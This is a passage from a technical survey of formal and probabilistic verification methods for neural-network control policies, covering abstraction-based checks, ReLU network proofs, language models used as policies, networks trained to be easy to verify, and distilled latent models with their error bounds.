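Octagons gave the lowest bounds both with and without merging. Bacci and Parker see no advantage in template polyhedra on this task. The polyhedra did badly with merging, but without it they were the fastest of the three shapes, and their bound was close to the others. Loosening the threshold on how much the probabilities may vary saved more time than any change of shape. With a threshold of 0.5, octagons without merging took 52 minutes instead of 152, but the bound rose from 0.031 to 0.12.

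The first row has 24,184 abstract states, the most in the study, and that run came within four minutes of the time limit. Most of the time went into building the regions rather than solving the interval MDP. The pendulum was the hardest task, because its motion is strongly non-linear and the agent has three actions. Boxes with the loose threshold gave a bound of 0.057 in about 70 minutes, with 14,726 abstract states if merged and 16,695 if not. Runs with other shapes or tighter thresholds timed out.

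The cruise-control task also shows that a short horizon can be misleading. The starting region includes a car that is 3 metres behind the one in front and closing in at 4 metres per second. Even with full braking, at 1 m/s², it needs 4² / 2 = 8 metres to match the other car's speed, so it is certain to crash whatever the network does. Under full braking, the collision comes after about 0.84 seconds. The bound of 0.031 is correct only because the seven steps end before the impact.

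### Forty seconds of collision avoidance

In *Generating probabilistic safety guarantees for neural network controllers*, Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) checked neural networks over a horizon of 40 steps. The networks, loosely based on a real family of collision-avoidance systems called ACAS X, warn pilots of an approaching aircraft and advise them to climb, descend or carry on. They imitate a large table of optimal decisions, which needs about a thousand times as much storage as the networks, and were not trained directly by a reinforcement-learning algorithm.

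A state consists of the difference in altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, the time until they come within 500 feet of each other horizontally, and the previous advice. There are nine possible pieces of advice, and a separate network for each possible previous piece. Each network has five hidden layers of 25 neurons and a total of 2,959 weights and biases. A failure is a near collision, in which the aircraft are less than 100 feet apart vertically when the horizontal distance falls below 500 feet. Each step lasts one second and that moment is at most 40 seconds away, so a run has at most 40 steps.

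MOSAIC creates new boxes as it follows the system forward. Katz and colleagues instead divide the whole state space into cells once and use the same cells for every step, so a longer horizon does not by itself require more cells. However, the region that a cell leads to usually overlaps several other cells. To keep the result an upper bound, the method assigns the whole probability of each outcome to the most dangerous cell it overlaps. It also assumes the worst action wherever the network might pick more than one within a cell.

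Both sources of error shrink as the cells get smaller, but using small cells everywhere would take too much computation. The program starts with one cell that covers everything and splits it wherever the network's output varies. To save time, it first queries the network at a cell's corners and, if the outputs differ, splits the cell without a full analysis. During the probability calculation, it also splits cells whose possible successors differ widely in risk.

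Katz and colleagues measured the effect on a reduced version of the task, in which the other aircraft always descends at 90 feet per second. The bounds are for the most dangerous situation 40 seconds ahead:

| Largest difference in risk between successors before a cell is split | Cells | Time | Bound on near-collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| no limit | 340,000 | 157 s | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 s | 1.0 |
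| 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 s | 0.372 |
| 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 s | 0.0305 |
| 0.005, with the same limit between actions | 12 million | 6,336 s | 0.0268 |

The network is the same in every row, so the fall from 1.0 to 0.0268 comes entirely from reducing the method's error. That reduction took 35 times as many cells. Twelve million cells is nearly seven times the number of states in COOL-MC's largest checked chain, but a uniform grid of the smallest cells would have needed 236 million.

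The full task took about ten days on nine processor cores and gave a bound of 0.0605. This is a high risk for a safety system, but the model of the aircraft is deliberately pessimistic, because the pilot accelerates the wrong way 20% of the time when the network has advised a climb or descent. Katz and colleagues compared their results with 1,000 simulated flights from each of many starting points. The bounds were never lower than the simulated rates and were mostly close to them.

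State explosion affects cells as well, since in the worst case their number grows exponentially with the number of network inputs. Katz and colleagues therefore rule out networks that take images as input.

### Why the horizon is so short

The number of boxes multiplies when a program follows the system forward, as MOSAIC does. A sticky action gives each box two successors. If a boundary between actions then cuts each successor in two, one box becomes four after one step and 16,384 after seven. MOSAIC's first pendulum model had up to about 160,000 abstract states. If it grew from a single box at a constant rate, the number of boxes increased about 5.4 times per step. At that rate, ten steps would require about 25 million boxes, and 20 steps hundreds of trillions. The rate would be somewhat lower if the model started from several boxes, but the growth would still be exponential.

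The boxes can also grow when the true set of states does not. Suppose the possible states form a square and each step of the system turns it by 45 degrees. After one step, the smallest upright box around the square is 1.41 times as wide as the square. The next step turns this whole box, including its empty corners, so the next box has to be wider again. After six steps, the box is eight times as wide as the original square. An octagon has diagonal sides and fits the turned square exactly, which helps explain why octagons gave lower bounds on the tasks above.

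A fixed set of cells does not grow, but errors build up in another way. For example, a robot stands between 1 and 2 metres from the edge of a cliff. At each step it moves half a metre away from the edge with probability 0.9 and slips half a metre towards it with probability 0.1. The probability r that it ever gets half a metre closer to the edge satisfies r = 0.1 + 0.9 · r², because after a move away it has to lose half a metre twice. The relevant solution is r = 1/9. To fall, the robot has to lose half a metre at least three times, so the probability that it ever falls is at most (1/9)³, or about 0.0014.

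Now divide the ground into cells one metre wide. A robot in the second cell that moves away from the edge ends up between 1.5 and 2.5 metres from it. This range overlaps the second and third cells, and the method has to assume the second, which is more dangerous. A slip leads to between 0.5 and 1.5 metres, so the method assumes the first cell. A robot in the first cell that moves away may still be in the first cell afterwards, and one that slips may go over the edge. In the abstract model the robot therefore never gets any further from the cliff, and any two slips count as a fall, however many safe steps lie between them. The bound is the probability of at least two slips:

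| Horizon | Bound with one-metre cells | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| 7 steps | 0.15 | at most 0.0014 |
| 20 steps | 0.61 | at most 0.0014 |
| 40 steps | 0.92 | at most 0.0014 |
| 100 steps | 0.9997 | at most 0.0014 |

With half-metre cells, every move leads from one cell exactly to the next, and the bound falls to 0.0014 for any horizon. Real systems rarely match their cells this exactly, and when they don't, only smaller cells keep the error low.

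Marzari and colleagues describe the same build-up of error in methods that calculate which states a controller can reach, without probabilities. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further, calling even approximate sets of reachable states intractable to compute as runs get longer.

### Results since 2022

No region-based check published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have clearly exceeded these limits for a neural policy. Comparisons are difficult because, as Marzari and colleagues point out, checks over many steps have no standard benchmarks.

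The longest stated horizon is 200 steps, in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025). The paper studies Mountain Car, in which a car has to gain momentum between two hills to reach the top of one. A vision network estimates the car's position from a noisy image, and a second network, trained by reinforcement learning, picks the action. Peper and colleagues divided position and speed into 1,008 tiles and recorded 100 images in each to measure the error in the position estimates. They used these data to build an interval MDP with about 23,000 transitions in about 300 seconds.

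For two starting states, they report a probability of at least 0.9991 that the car reaches the goal within 200 steps. In one, the car starts at position 0.2, moving at its top speed of 0.07 per step, and needs only about four steps to reach the goal at 0.45. In the other, it needs about three. Because both trips are so short, the result does not show that the method can follow a car through the long climb from the valley.

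The guarantee is also statistical, because the intervals are estimated from a limited number of images. It holds at a chosen confidence level, and only if the images encountered in use resemble those in the data. The study's main contribution is a test for this resemblance.

Peper and colleagues varied the size of the tiles on a simpler task, in which an agent moves towards a target on a plane. The guaranteed probability of success was 0.067 with tiles 0.8 units wide and 0.695 with tiles 0.75 units wide. Such a small change in width can hardly explain such a large increase, so the position of the tile edges probably matters too, as it does for the robot on the cliff. Peper and colleagues name scalability as the most obvious limitation of their approach.

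The size of the interval MDP does not limit these methods. *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2023) solved interval MDPs with hundreds of millions of transitions, and its method can also handle an unlimited horizon. But the method designs its own controller, for systems with linear dynamics. That controller can give each state in a region its own input, so that all of them head for the same target point and only random noise spreads them out again. This keeps the error from growing from step to step. A trained network does not steer in this way, and verification has to take its actions as they are.

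Supermartingale certificates avoid the horizon problem because they bound the risk over unlimited time without a Markov model. A certificate is a function V that assigns a non-negative number to every state. To prove that a system reaches its goal safely with a probability of at least 99%, V must be at most 1 in every starting state and at least 100 in every unsafe state. V must also fall on average with each step until the system reaches the goal or V reaches 100. A non-negative quantity that starts at 1 and falls on average has at most a 1/100 probability of ever reaching 100. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, train a second neural network to serve as V and have proved probabilities as high as 99.9999%. Their procedure may also adjust the policy along the way, so the verified policy may differ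 from the original. *VeRecycle* (2025) describes this kind of training, in which a verifier returns counterexamples until none remain, as the state of the art. But the verifier still has to check the conditions on V across the whole continuous state space, which Badings and colleagues do by dividing it into cells. The number of dimensions therefore remains an obstacle, and *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) still names this check as a limit on scalability.

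## Why network size limits some methods and not others

To build a Markov chain, COOL-MC determines the network's action in one exact state at a time, which takes a single run of the network, called a forward pass. The region-based methods must determine which actions the network can pick anywhere in a region, which contains infinitely many states. Forward passes can't cover them all, so these methods require a proof about the network itself.

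A forward pass takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight, so the computation grows in proportion to the size of the network. The computation needed for a proof about the network can, in the worst case, double with every neuron added.

### Proving what a network does in a region

Most networks in these studies consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU computes a weighted sum z of its inputs, then outputs max(z, 0). It is "on" when z is positive and "off" otherwise.

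Take a tiny network with one input x, which lies between −1 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x) − 0.2.

As in MOSAIC, a negative output means the network picks a particular action, here pushing left. At x = 0.5 the output is 0.5 − 1 − 0.2 = −0.7, so the network pushes left. It also pushes left at every other point one might try, but testing individual points doesn't rule out an exception between them.

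Interval arithmetic covers all the points with the least computation. The first unit outputs between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 2, so y lies between −2.2 and 0.8. This range includes both negative and positive values, so it doesn't establish the sign of y. The upper bound is too high because it combines the first unit's output at x = 1 with the second unit's output at x = 0 or below.

A linear relaxation keeps track of the fact that both units depend on the same x. In MOSAIC, Bacci and Parker use a standard one. If a unit's input z can range from a negative value l to a positive value u, its output h satisfies three inequalities:

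- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u · (z − l) / (u − l)

Together they enclose the bent graph of the ReLU in a triangle. In the example, the first unit outputs at most (x + 1)/2, and the second outputs at least the larger of 0 and 2x. The upper bound on y is highest at x = 0, where it is 0.5 − 0 − 0.2 = 0.3. This bound is tighter than 0.8 but still not a proof.

The last resort is to split the interval at 0. For x below 0, both units are off and y = −0.2. For x above 0, both are on and y = x − 2x − 0.2, which is never more than −0.2. The network therefore pushes left everywhere in the interval. Alternating between bounding and splitting is called branch and bound, and MOSAIC uses it to divide its boxes by action. It works because a network whose units are all definitely on or off is a linear formula, which is easy to bound exactly.

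### One switch per neuron

For networks that choose at random, Bacci and Parker used a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unit gets a switch d that must be 0 or 1. If v is the unit's input and h its output, the constraints are

0 ≤ h − v ≤ M · d
0 ≤ h ≤ M · (1 − d)

where M is a constant at least as large as any value that can occur. Setting d to 0 forces h = v, so the unit is on. Setting it to 1 forces h = 0 and v ≤ 0, so the unit is off. The constraints therefore describe the network exactly, without a triangle.

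A solver then finds the lowest and highest score of each action in the region, which takes two programs per action. The pendulum network has three actions and two hidden layers of 64 neurons, so it needs six programs with 128 switches each.

The solver still has to branch, but on the switches. It typically begins by letting them take fractional values, which makes the problem easy but inexact. Adding the two upper limits above gives 2h ≤ v + M, or h ≤ (v + M)/2. For an input between −1 and 1 and M = 1, this is the same line as the top of the triangle. With M = 100, a unit whose input is 0 could output 50. A needlessly large M therefore makes the first estimate useless and leads to more branching, unless the solver can tighten that estimate.

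The network then converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Suppose that in some region the score for pushing left is between 1 and 2, and the score for pushing right is between 0 and 0.5. The probability of pushing left is then at most e² / (e² + e⁰) = 0.88 and at least e¹ / (e¹ + e^0.5) = 0.62. The true range may be narrower, since the highest score for one action and the lowest for the other may occur at different points in the region.

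### Why the worst case is exponential

A unit is undecided if it is on in one part of the region and off in another. With k undecided units there are 2ᵏ combinations of on and off, and in the worst case a proof has to cover each of them. Ten undecided units give 1,024 combinations, and thirty give more than a billion. MOSAIC's networks have 192 units, which would give about 6 × 10⁵⁷ combinations if all were undecided. At a single point no unit is undecided, so a forward pass takes little computation. Small boxes also reduce the number of combinations, because fewer units change state inside them.

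Better software is unlikely to remove this worst case. The problem is NP-hard, as Marzari and colleagues note, so no known algorithm avoids exponential growth on every instance, and branch and bound may need exponentially many calls to the verifier.

Many on/off combinations never occur, especially when the network has few inputs. With two inputs, each first-layer unit switches between on and off along a straight line, so 64 units divide the plane into at most 2,081 pieces. With four inputs the maximum is 679,121 pieces, and with 64 or more inputs all 2⁶⁴ combinations are possible. Later layers divide the pieces further. The pendulum and cartpole networks have only two and four inputs, so they are easier cases than their size alone suggests.

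The proof also has to be repeated for every abstract state. The whole analysis of the largest cruise-control model took 0.44 seconds per abstract state. At a minute per state, it would have taken 17 days. Bacci and Parker attribute the pendulum timeouts to both the number of abstract states and the time spent on the integer programs.

A verifier can limit the branching and accept looser bounds, or give up certainty. Marzari and colleagues describe PT-LiRPA, which extends linear relaxation to bound the probability of an unsafe action within a region. Most of the verifiers in their survey accept plain or convolutional networks and analyse single decisions. They list only one verifier for transformers, the architecture behind language models, and judge it not ready for reinforcement-learning policies.

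### How large the networks have been

The published architectures are enough to calculate the number of weights and biases. In a fully connected network, a layer with m inputs and n neurons has m · n weights and n biases. The bridge-maintenance network has 7 inputs, four hidden layers of 512 neurons and, if it has one output for each of the 64 joint actions, a total of

(7 · 512 + 512) + 3 · (512 · 512 + 512) + (512 · 64 + 64) = 824,896.

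| Task | Kind of check | Hidden layers | Hidden neurons | Weights and biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole (2020) | regions | 3 × 64 | 192 | 8,770 |
| Aircraft collision warnings (2021) | regions | 5 × 25 | 125 | 2,959 per network |
| Pendulum, random choice (2022) | regions | 2 × 64 | 128 | about 4,500 |
| Three bridges (2026) | points | 4 × 512 | 2,048 | about 825,000 |

The bridge network is 94 times the size of the cartpole network, but Gross and colleagues still built and checked its chain of 27,856 states in 51 seconds. The forward passes for these states take about 23 billion multiplications in total, which an ordinary processor can do in seconds.

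These counts reflect what researchers chose to test. Balancing a pole doesn't require a large network, so there was little reason to try one, and the cartpole network's 8,770 weights are not a measured limit of the region methods. The bridge network's size is even weaker evidence of a limit for point queries, because a network a thousand times larger would still answer them.

### Language models as policies

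*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) tested this with five open language models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. For each state, the program writes a prompt containing an explanation of the task, the current state and a request for the name of an action. A parser extracts the action from the reply, or uses a default action if it finds none. The rest of the procedure is the same as for any other network in COOL-MC. The random seeds are fixed, so the same prompt always produces the same reply.

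The table gives the results for Frozen Lake and for a small stock-market simulation in which the agent must avoid bankruptcy. The last row is for a small network trained by reinforcement learning.

| Policy | Parameters | Frozen Lake: states, time | Probability of falling in | Stock market: states, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.5 billion | 17, 15,276 s | 0.98 | stopped after 5 hours |
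| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 17, 13 s | 0.97 | 691, 678 s |
| Gemma 3n | 4 billion (effective) | 17, 3 s | 0.96 | 48, 10 s |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 17, 14 s | 0.96 | 94, 133 s |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 4, 0.5 s | 0 | 48, 8 s |
| Trained network | small | 14, under 1 s | 0.18 | 130, under 1 s |

Four of the five models performed very poorly at Frozen Lake. Mistral never fell into a hole, but its Markov chain has only four states and ten transitions. Only a policy of always choosing "up" produces such a chain, and that policy never reaches the goal.

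The largest model has about 800,000 times as many parameters as MOSAIC's cartpole network. The method uses the language model as a lookup table and doesn't analyze its internals, so the larger size is not an advance in proving properties of networks. The 691-state chain required at most 691 replies, and a list of those replies would produce the same chain and the same 0.15 probability of bankruptcy. The result is exact for that list but doesn't extend to other states or to a differently worded prompt, since either could produce a different action.

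The time per reply does grow. Llama took about one second per state. DeepSeek-R1, the smallest of the five models, took an average of 15 minutes per state on Frozen Lake, probably because it writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. The length of the reply therefore affected this time far more than the number of parameters did.

The largest chain COOL-MC has checked has 1,771,561 states and took 65 minutes to build. At Llama's speed it would take 20 days, and at DeepSeek-R1's speed it would take 50 years. Faster hardware would shorten both times. Running many machines in parallel would too, because the reply for one state doesn't depend on the replies for others.

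### Networks trained to be easy to check

Region proofs are hard because an ordinary network can behave differently at every point of a region. Some researchers avoid this problem by training networks whose behavior cannot vary in this way.

*Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) divides the state space into boxes before training. The network receives the lower and upper limits of the box that contains the state instead of the exact state, so a task with two variables needs four inputs. Every state in a box therefore leads to the same action, so one forward pass gives the action for the whole box.

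The verifier still has to compute which boxes can follow each box, but it no longer needs the network's weights to do so. In Mountain Car, for example, the network might pick a push of 0.001 for a box with positions p from 0 to 0.2 and velocities v from 0 to 0.02. The next position, p + v, then lies between 0 and 0.22, and the next velocity, v + 0.001 − 0.0025 · cos(3p), lies between −0.0015 and 0.0189. The box's successors are all the boxes that overlap these ranges.

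If a requirement fails, Trainify splits the boxes where it failed and continues training with the finer division. It splits them only along the variables that appear in the requirement, since halving all n variables would turn each box into 2ⁿ smaller ones. Jin and colleagues verified all 16 combinations of network and requirement that they tried, on six control tasks, and the networks earned about as much reward as ordinary ones. They also tried Verisig 2.0, a verifier for ordinary networks, which succeeded in 8 of the 16 cases. Six of the other eight involved requirements that it doesn't support.

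Assigning one action to each box can require many boxes. *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks* (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, 2023) instead gives each box a linear rule of the form a = b + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + …, where a is the strength of the control action. The network outputs the coefficients for each box, and the verifier extracts them in less than 0.05 seconds and then no longer uses the network. With these linear rules, Cartpole needed 16 boxes instead of 254 to reach the same reward.

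Both designs make checking time almost independent of network size. In the table, Tora is a cart on a spring and B5 is a standard control problem with three variables. The Trainify times are for one round of checking.

| Task | Hidden layers | Ordinary network, Verisig 2.0 | Specially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 2 × 16 | 45.5 s | 26.8 s (Trainify) |
| Mountain Car | 2 × 200 | 3,709 s | 29.1 s (Trainify) |
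| Tora | 3 × 100 | 1,271 s | 1,132 s (Trainify) |
| Tora | 3 × 200 | 6,829 s | 1,242 s (Trainify) |
| B5 | 3 × 100 | 157 s | 3.24 s (linear rules) |
| B5 | 4 × 200 | 1,443 s | 3.29 s (linear rules) |

Even for the ordinary networks, running time grows far less than exponentially with the number of neurons. On Mountain Car, a network with 12.5 times as many neurons took 82 times as long. Verisig 2.0 approximates the network instead of working through every combination, which makes its results less accurate. On one task, its bounds were too loose to determine whether the system always reaches its target.

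The largest system that Tian and colleagues checked was a quadrotor with 12 variables. They followed it for 15 steps in 1,054 seconds, while two verifiers for ordinary networks completed only two steps in two hours. The method was fast because the quadrotor needed only one box, which means a single set of linear rules covers the entire state space. The controller has three control actions with 13 coefficients each, so it amounts to 39 numbers however many weights the network has, and that is evidently enough for this task. A task that needs a large network would need many more boxes, and the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of variables.

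Neither study calculates probabilities. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with Abstract Training*, apply the idea to networks that choose actions at random. They too train the network on regions instead of exact states, so one query gives the action probabilities for a whole region, without integer programs or intervals for these probabilities. They model the trained policy as an MDP and reuse abstract states to keep the model small. They report tighter upper bounds on the risk, over longer horizons, than the previous best method.

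All three approaches require the developer to train the policy this way from the start, so they don't help with an existing conventional network.

### Weights written by a language model

A language model can also write a policy network instead of acting as the policy. To test this, Gross gave two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, the PRISM model of a task, the requirement and the shape of the network. Each then had to write out every weight without training the network.

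This is possible because ReLUs can express simple rules exactly. For a whole number f and a threshold c,

ReLU(f − c + 1) − ReLU(f − c)

equals 1 if f is at least c and 0 otherwise. If g₁ and g₂ are two such results, then ReLU(g₁ + g₂ − 1) equals 1 only if both of them do. A rule such as "if the row is at least 3 and the column at least 2, go left" therefore takes four neurons in the first layer and one in the second. Built this way, a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons has room for 16 thresholds and 32 rules.

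All 18 runs on the three main tasks produced a policy with the best possible probability at the first attempt. The networks had at most 1,606 weights and biases, and the largest model had 16,496 states. COOL-MC could have checked much larger networks, but the language models had trouble writing even these. Of 95 answers, 40 had the wrong shape, and in 38 of those a weight matrix had 30, 31, 33 or 34 rows instead of 32, apparently because the language models miscounted the rows. Writing a network the size of the one for the bridges would require placing 825,000 numbers correctly.

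Checking a network's behavior in individual states reveals little about its behavior in others. In the taxi task, six networks completed two jobs with probability 1. When Gross checked the same networks on three jobs, four completed all three with probability 1 and two did so with probability 0. The first check stopped at the end of the second job, so it did not query the networks in later states.

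The share of states in which a policy picks an optimal action doesn't show whether it meets a requirement, so the Markov chain it induces still has to be checked. One taxi network picked an optimal action in only 39% of states but still completed both jobs with probability 1, because its mistakes didn't affect the outcome. Another had to complete both jobs without its fuel ever falling below four units while it carried a passenger, and it initially did so with probability 1. The language model then edited this network to fix suboptimal actions. The edits raised the share of optimal actions from 37.9% to 98.4% but lowered the probability of meeting the requirement to 0. One round of feedback from the model checker restored that probability to 1.

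### Quantum policies

Quantum policies are an exception to the rule that querying a policy at a single state takes little computation. They replace the neural network with a quantum circuit that has adjustable parameters, and measuring the circuit yields the action. *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross, 2025) simulates the circuit on an ordinary computer, calculates the exact probability of each action, including the effect of hardware noise, and then builds the Markov chain as usual.

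The largest chain, for the road-crossing game Freeway, has 496 states. It took 84 seconds with the quantum policy and 4 seconds with a conventional network. The quantum circuits are tiny. The paper's example has four quantum bits and 24 adjustable parameters.

To account for noise, the simulation stores a matrix with 2ⁿ rows and 2ⁿ columns for n quantum bits, so each additional bit quadruples the memory. For a single state of the environment, four bits need 256 entries and twenty need about a trillion, or 17.6 terabytes at 16 bytes per entry. Gross points out that a circuit large enough to need a quantum computer may be too large to simulate and therefore to check.

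## Replacing the policy or its environment with a smaller model

COOL-MC and the region-based methods both need an explicit description of the environment, and the region-based methods usually also need proofs about the network. Some researchers instead replace the policy, the environment or both with a model small enough to check directly.

### Decision trees

A decision tree picks an action by applying a series of simple tests. For cartpole, it might check whether the pole leans to the right, then whether it is turning faster than some limit, and then push left or right. In 2018, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published VIPER, a method that extracts such a tree from a trained network by imitation. VIPER runs the current tree, records which action the network would have taken in each state, adds these examples to the training data and fits a new tree, giving more weight to states where a wrong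 action would lose a lot of reward. Bastani and colleagues gave non-probabilistic proofs that one extracted tree never loses a simplified game of Pong and that another keeps the cartpole stable.

Trees suit region-based checks because each leaf covers a box of states that all receive the same action. A tree with ten levels has at most 1,024 leaves. These boxes can be read directly from the tree, without the branch-and-bound search that MOSAIC needs to find them. The successor boxes still grow from step to step, so using a tree does little to lengthen the horizon. A tree has no advantage for checking a finite model, because COOL-MC can query the original network just as well.

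This may be why probabilistic checks of extracted trees seem to be rare. Alamdari, Avni and colleagues (2020) applied model checking to trees extracted from reinforcement-learning policies, but searched for individual runs of interest instead of calculating probabilities. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, also point out that this work gives no guarantee on the quality of the abstraction. Their method replaces both the policy and the environment, and measures the resulting error.

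### Turning a spacecraft into 14 bits

The largest task they tried is Lunar Lander, a standard exercise in which a spacecraft has to land safely. Its state has eight variables: two for position, two for speed, one for the angle, one for the angular speed, and one for each of the two legs' contact with the ground. Each action is two numbers between −1 and 1 that control the engines. The method needs only a simulator, not the equations of motion.

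It learns a latent model with three main parts:

- The encoder φ is a neural network that turns a real state s into a short binary code φ(s). Each possible code is one latent state.
- The latent transitions give the probability of each next code, given the current code and action.
- The latent policy picks an action from the code alone. Where the real actions are continuous, it picks from a few latent actions, and a decoder turns its choice into engine settings.

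In the later of two versions, a Lunar Lander code has 14 bits, which allows 2¹⁴ = 16,384 latent states. Seven bits hold labels, such as "motors off" or "end of episode", so the encoder can never assign a safe code to an unsafe state. That leaves seven bits, or 128 combinations, for everything else about the spacecraft. Many of the 16,384 possible codes probably never occur, since the craft can't lean left and right at once.

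The procedure starts from a policy already trained in the usual way. The program runs this policy in the simulator, records the transitions and trains the latent model to reproduce them. During this training, the latent policy learns to imitate the original, which is why the method is called distillation. The program then runs the latent policy in the simulator to measure how well the latent model predicts what happens. The latent model is an ordinary finite MDP, so a model checker can compute probabilities on it.

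### Two ways to train the latent model

The 2021 version uses a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and reconstruct it. Training maximises a lower bound on the probability that the latent model would generate the recorded runs, which reduces the model's prediction error only indirectly. Training also tends to end with the encoder giving every state the same code, which is useless. To prevent this, Delgrange and colleagues had to adjust the training objective gradually and replay some transitions more often than others.

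That version also predicted each bit of the next code independently. Suppose a state leads to the goal half the time and to an unsafe state the other half, with one bit for "goal" and one for "unsafe". Each bit is 1 with probability 0.5, so predicting them independently gives a probability of 0.25 to a state that is both goal and unsafe, which never occurs. Delgrange and colleagues worked around the problem by running the simulator for 200,000 steps after training and counting the transitions.

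*Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) instead minimises the Wasserstein distance, which is the least probability that must be moved between outcomes, weighted by how far it moves, to turn one distribution into another. The training objective now includes the prediction error, the codes stay spread out without special measures, and the model predicts each bit from the bits before it. Distillation became up to ten times faster.

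### From losses to a guarantee

The method measures two losses, both averaged over the states that the latent policy visits in the real environment. The reward loss is the difference between real and predicted rewards. The transition loss L is half the sum of the absolute differences between the real and predicted probabilities of each possible next code. If the lander always moves to code A, but the latent model gives A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3, the loss in that state is 0.3.

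Only the transition loss matters for the probability of reaching some set of states, such as a failure. The guarantee concerns a discounted probability, which weights an event after t steps by γᵗ, with a discount factor γ slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a failure after 69 steps counts about half as much as an immediate one. Equivalently, a run stops at random with a probability of 1% at every step, so it lasts 100 steps on average.

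Let D be the average difference between the real and the latent discounted probability over the states visited. In a single step, the latent model may put some probability on the wrong codes. Since all the values lie between 0 and 1, this changes the result by at most L on average. From the next state onwards the average difference is D again, because in the long run the policy visits the same mix of states at every step. Both errors occur one step later, so γ multiplies them:

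D ≤ γ · (L + D), and therefore D ≤ γ · L / (1 − γ).

The true transition loss is unknown, but the program can estimate an upper bound on it from runs. At each step, it calculates 1 minus the probability that the latent model gave to the code that came next, and it then averages these numbers. Apart from sampling error, the average is never lower than the true loss, but it can be higher. For example, if a fair coin decides between two next codes and the model correctly gives each a probability of 0.5, the true loss is 0 but the estimate is 0.5.

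In 2021, Delgrange and colleagues estimated the losses to within 0.01 with 99.5% confidence. Their formula requires ln(4/0.005) / (2 · 0.01²), or about 33,400 steps. That looks cheap, but at γ = 0.99 the bound multiplies the loss by 99, so an error of 0.01 in the loss becomes an error of 0.99 in a probability. Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, give the number of steps needed to know the bound itself to within ε, with a probability of error δ:

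T ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2 · ε² · (1 − γ)²).

For ε = 0.01, δ = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, this is about 265 million steps.

### Results on five control tasks

The table gives the results of the 2023 version with γ = 0.99. In Acrobot, the agent swings a two-jointed arm up to a target height. The "guaranteed gap" column, which is 99 times the transition loss, gives an upper bound on the average difference between real and latent failure probabilities.

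| Task | Variables | Latent states | Transition loss | Guaranteed gap | Measured gap in return | Discounted failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 4 | 512 | 0.400 | 39.6 | 3.71 | 0.032 |
| Mountain Car | 2 | 1,024 | 0.382 | 37.8 | 2.84 | 0 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 8,192 | 0.649 | 64.3 | 2.22 | 0.002 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8,192 | 0.540 | 53.4 | 4.33 | 0.035 |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | 16,384 | 0.131 | 13.0 | 0.037 | 0.070 |

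Lunar Lander has the lowest guaranteed bound of the five, but even that bound, 13, is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. The losses in the 2021 paper were mostly between 0.2 and 0.6. The paper presents them as upper bounds on the gap, but its own formula multiplies them by γ / (1 − γ), which gives 20 to 59 at a discount factor of 0.99.

The bound for Lunar Lander drops below 1 only if γ is less than 0.884. A run that continues after each step with probability 0.884 lasts fewer than nine steps on average. Limiting the gap to 0.1 at γ = 0.99 would require a transition loss of about 0.001, 130 times lower than the measured loss.

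The actual error may be much smaller than the bound. To check, Delgrange and colleagues compared the latent policy's discounted return in the simulator with its return computed on the latent model. For Lunar Lander the two differed by only 0.037. If these returns use the scaled rewards that the theory assumes, they could range from −50 to 50, so even the pendulum's gap of 4.33 is moderate. But this comparison measures average reward and doesn't guarantee anything about failures.

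A latent model can have a transition loss as low as Lunar Lander's and still be badly wrong about safety, so the size of the bound is not merely a weakness of the proof. Suppose a system fails with probability 0.15 at every step and restarts after each failure, while its latent model has no failures. The average transition loss is 0.15 / 1.15 = 0.130, just below Lunar Lander's. The true discounted probability of failure is 0.94, but it is 0 in the latent model.

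A low discounted failure probability doesn't by itself show that failures are rare. In Lunar Lander, where failure means that the episode ends without a safe landing, the discounted probability is 0.070. A policy that failed in every episode, but always after 264 steps, would have the same discounted probability.

In both papers, the distilled latent policies eventually reached about the same return in the simulator as the originals, and some did slightly better. This comparison uses the median of five training runs, with 30 test episodes at a time. The table shows the policies with the best compromise between return and losses for each task.

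The need to verify the latent model also limited its size. In 2021, the Lunar Lander model had 65,536 latent states and five latent actions. In 2023, Delgrange and colleagues reduced it to 16,384 states and three actions to make verification more scalable. A learned model can give every latent state some probability of coming next, and 16,384 states then have 268 million transitions for each action. That is five times as many transitions as in the largest chain COOL-MC has checked, although that chain has a hundred times as many states.

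### A guarantee about a different policy

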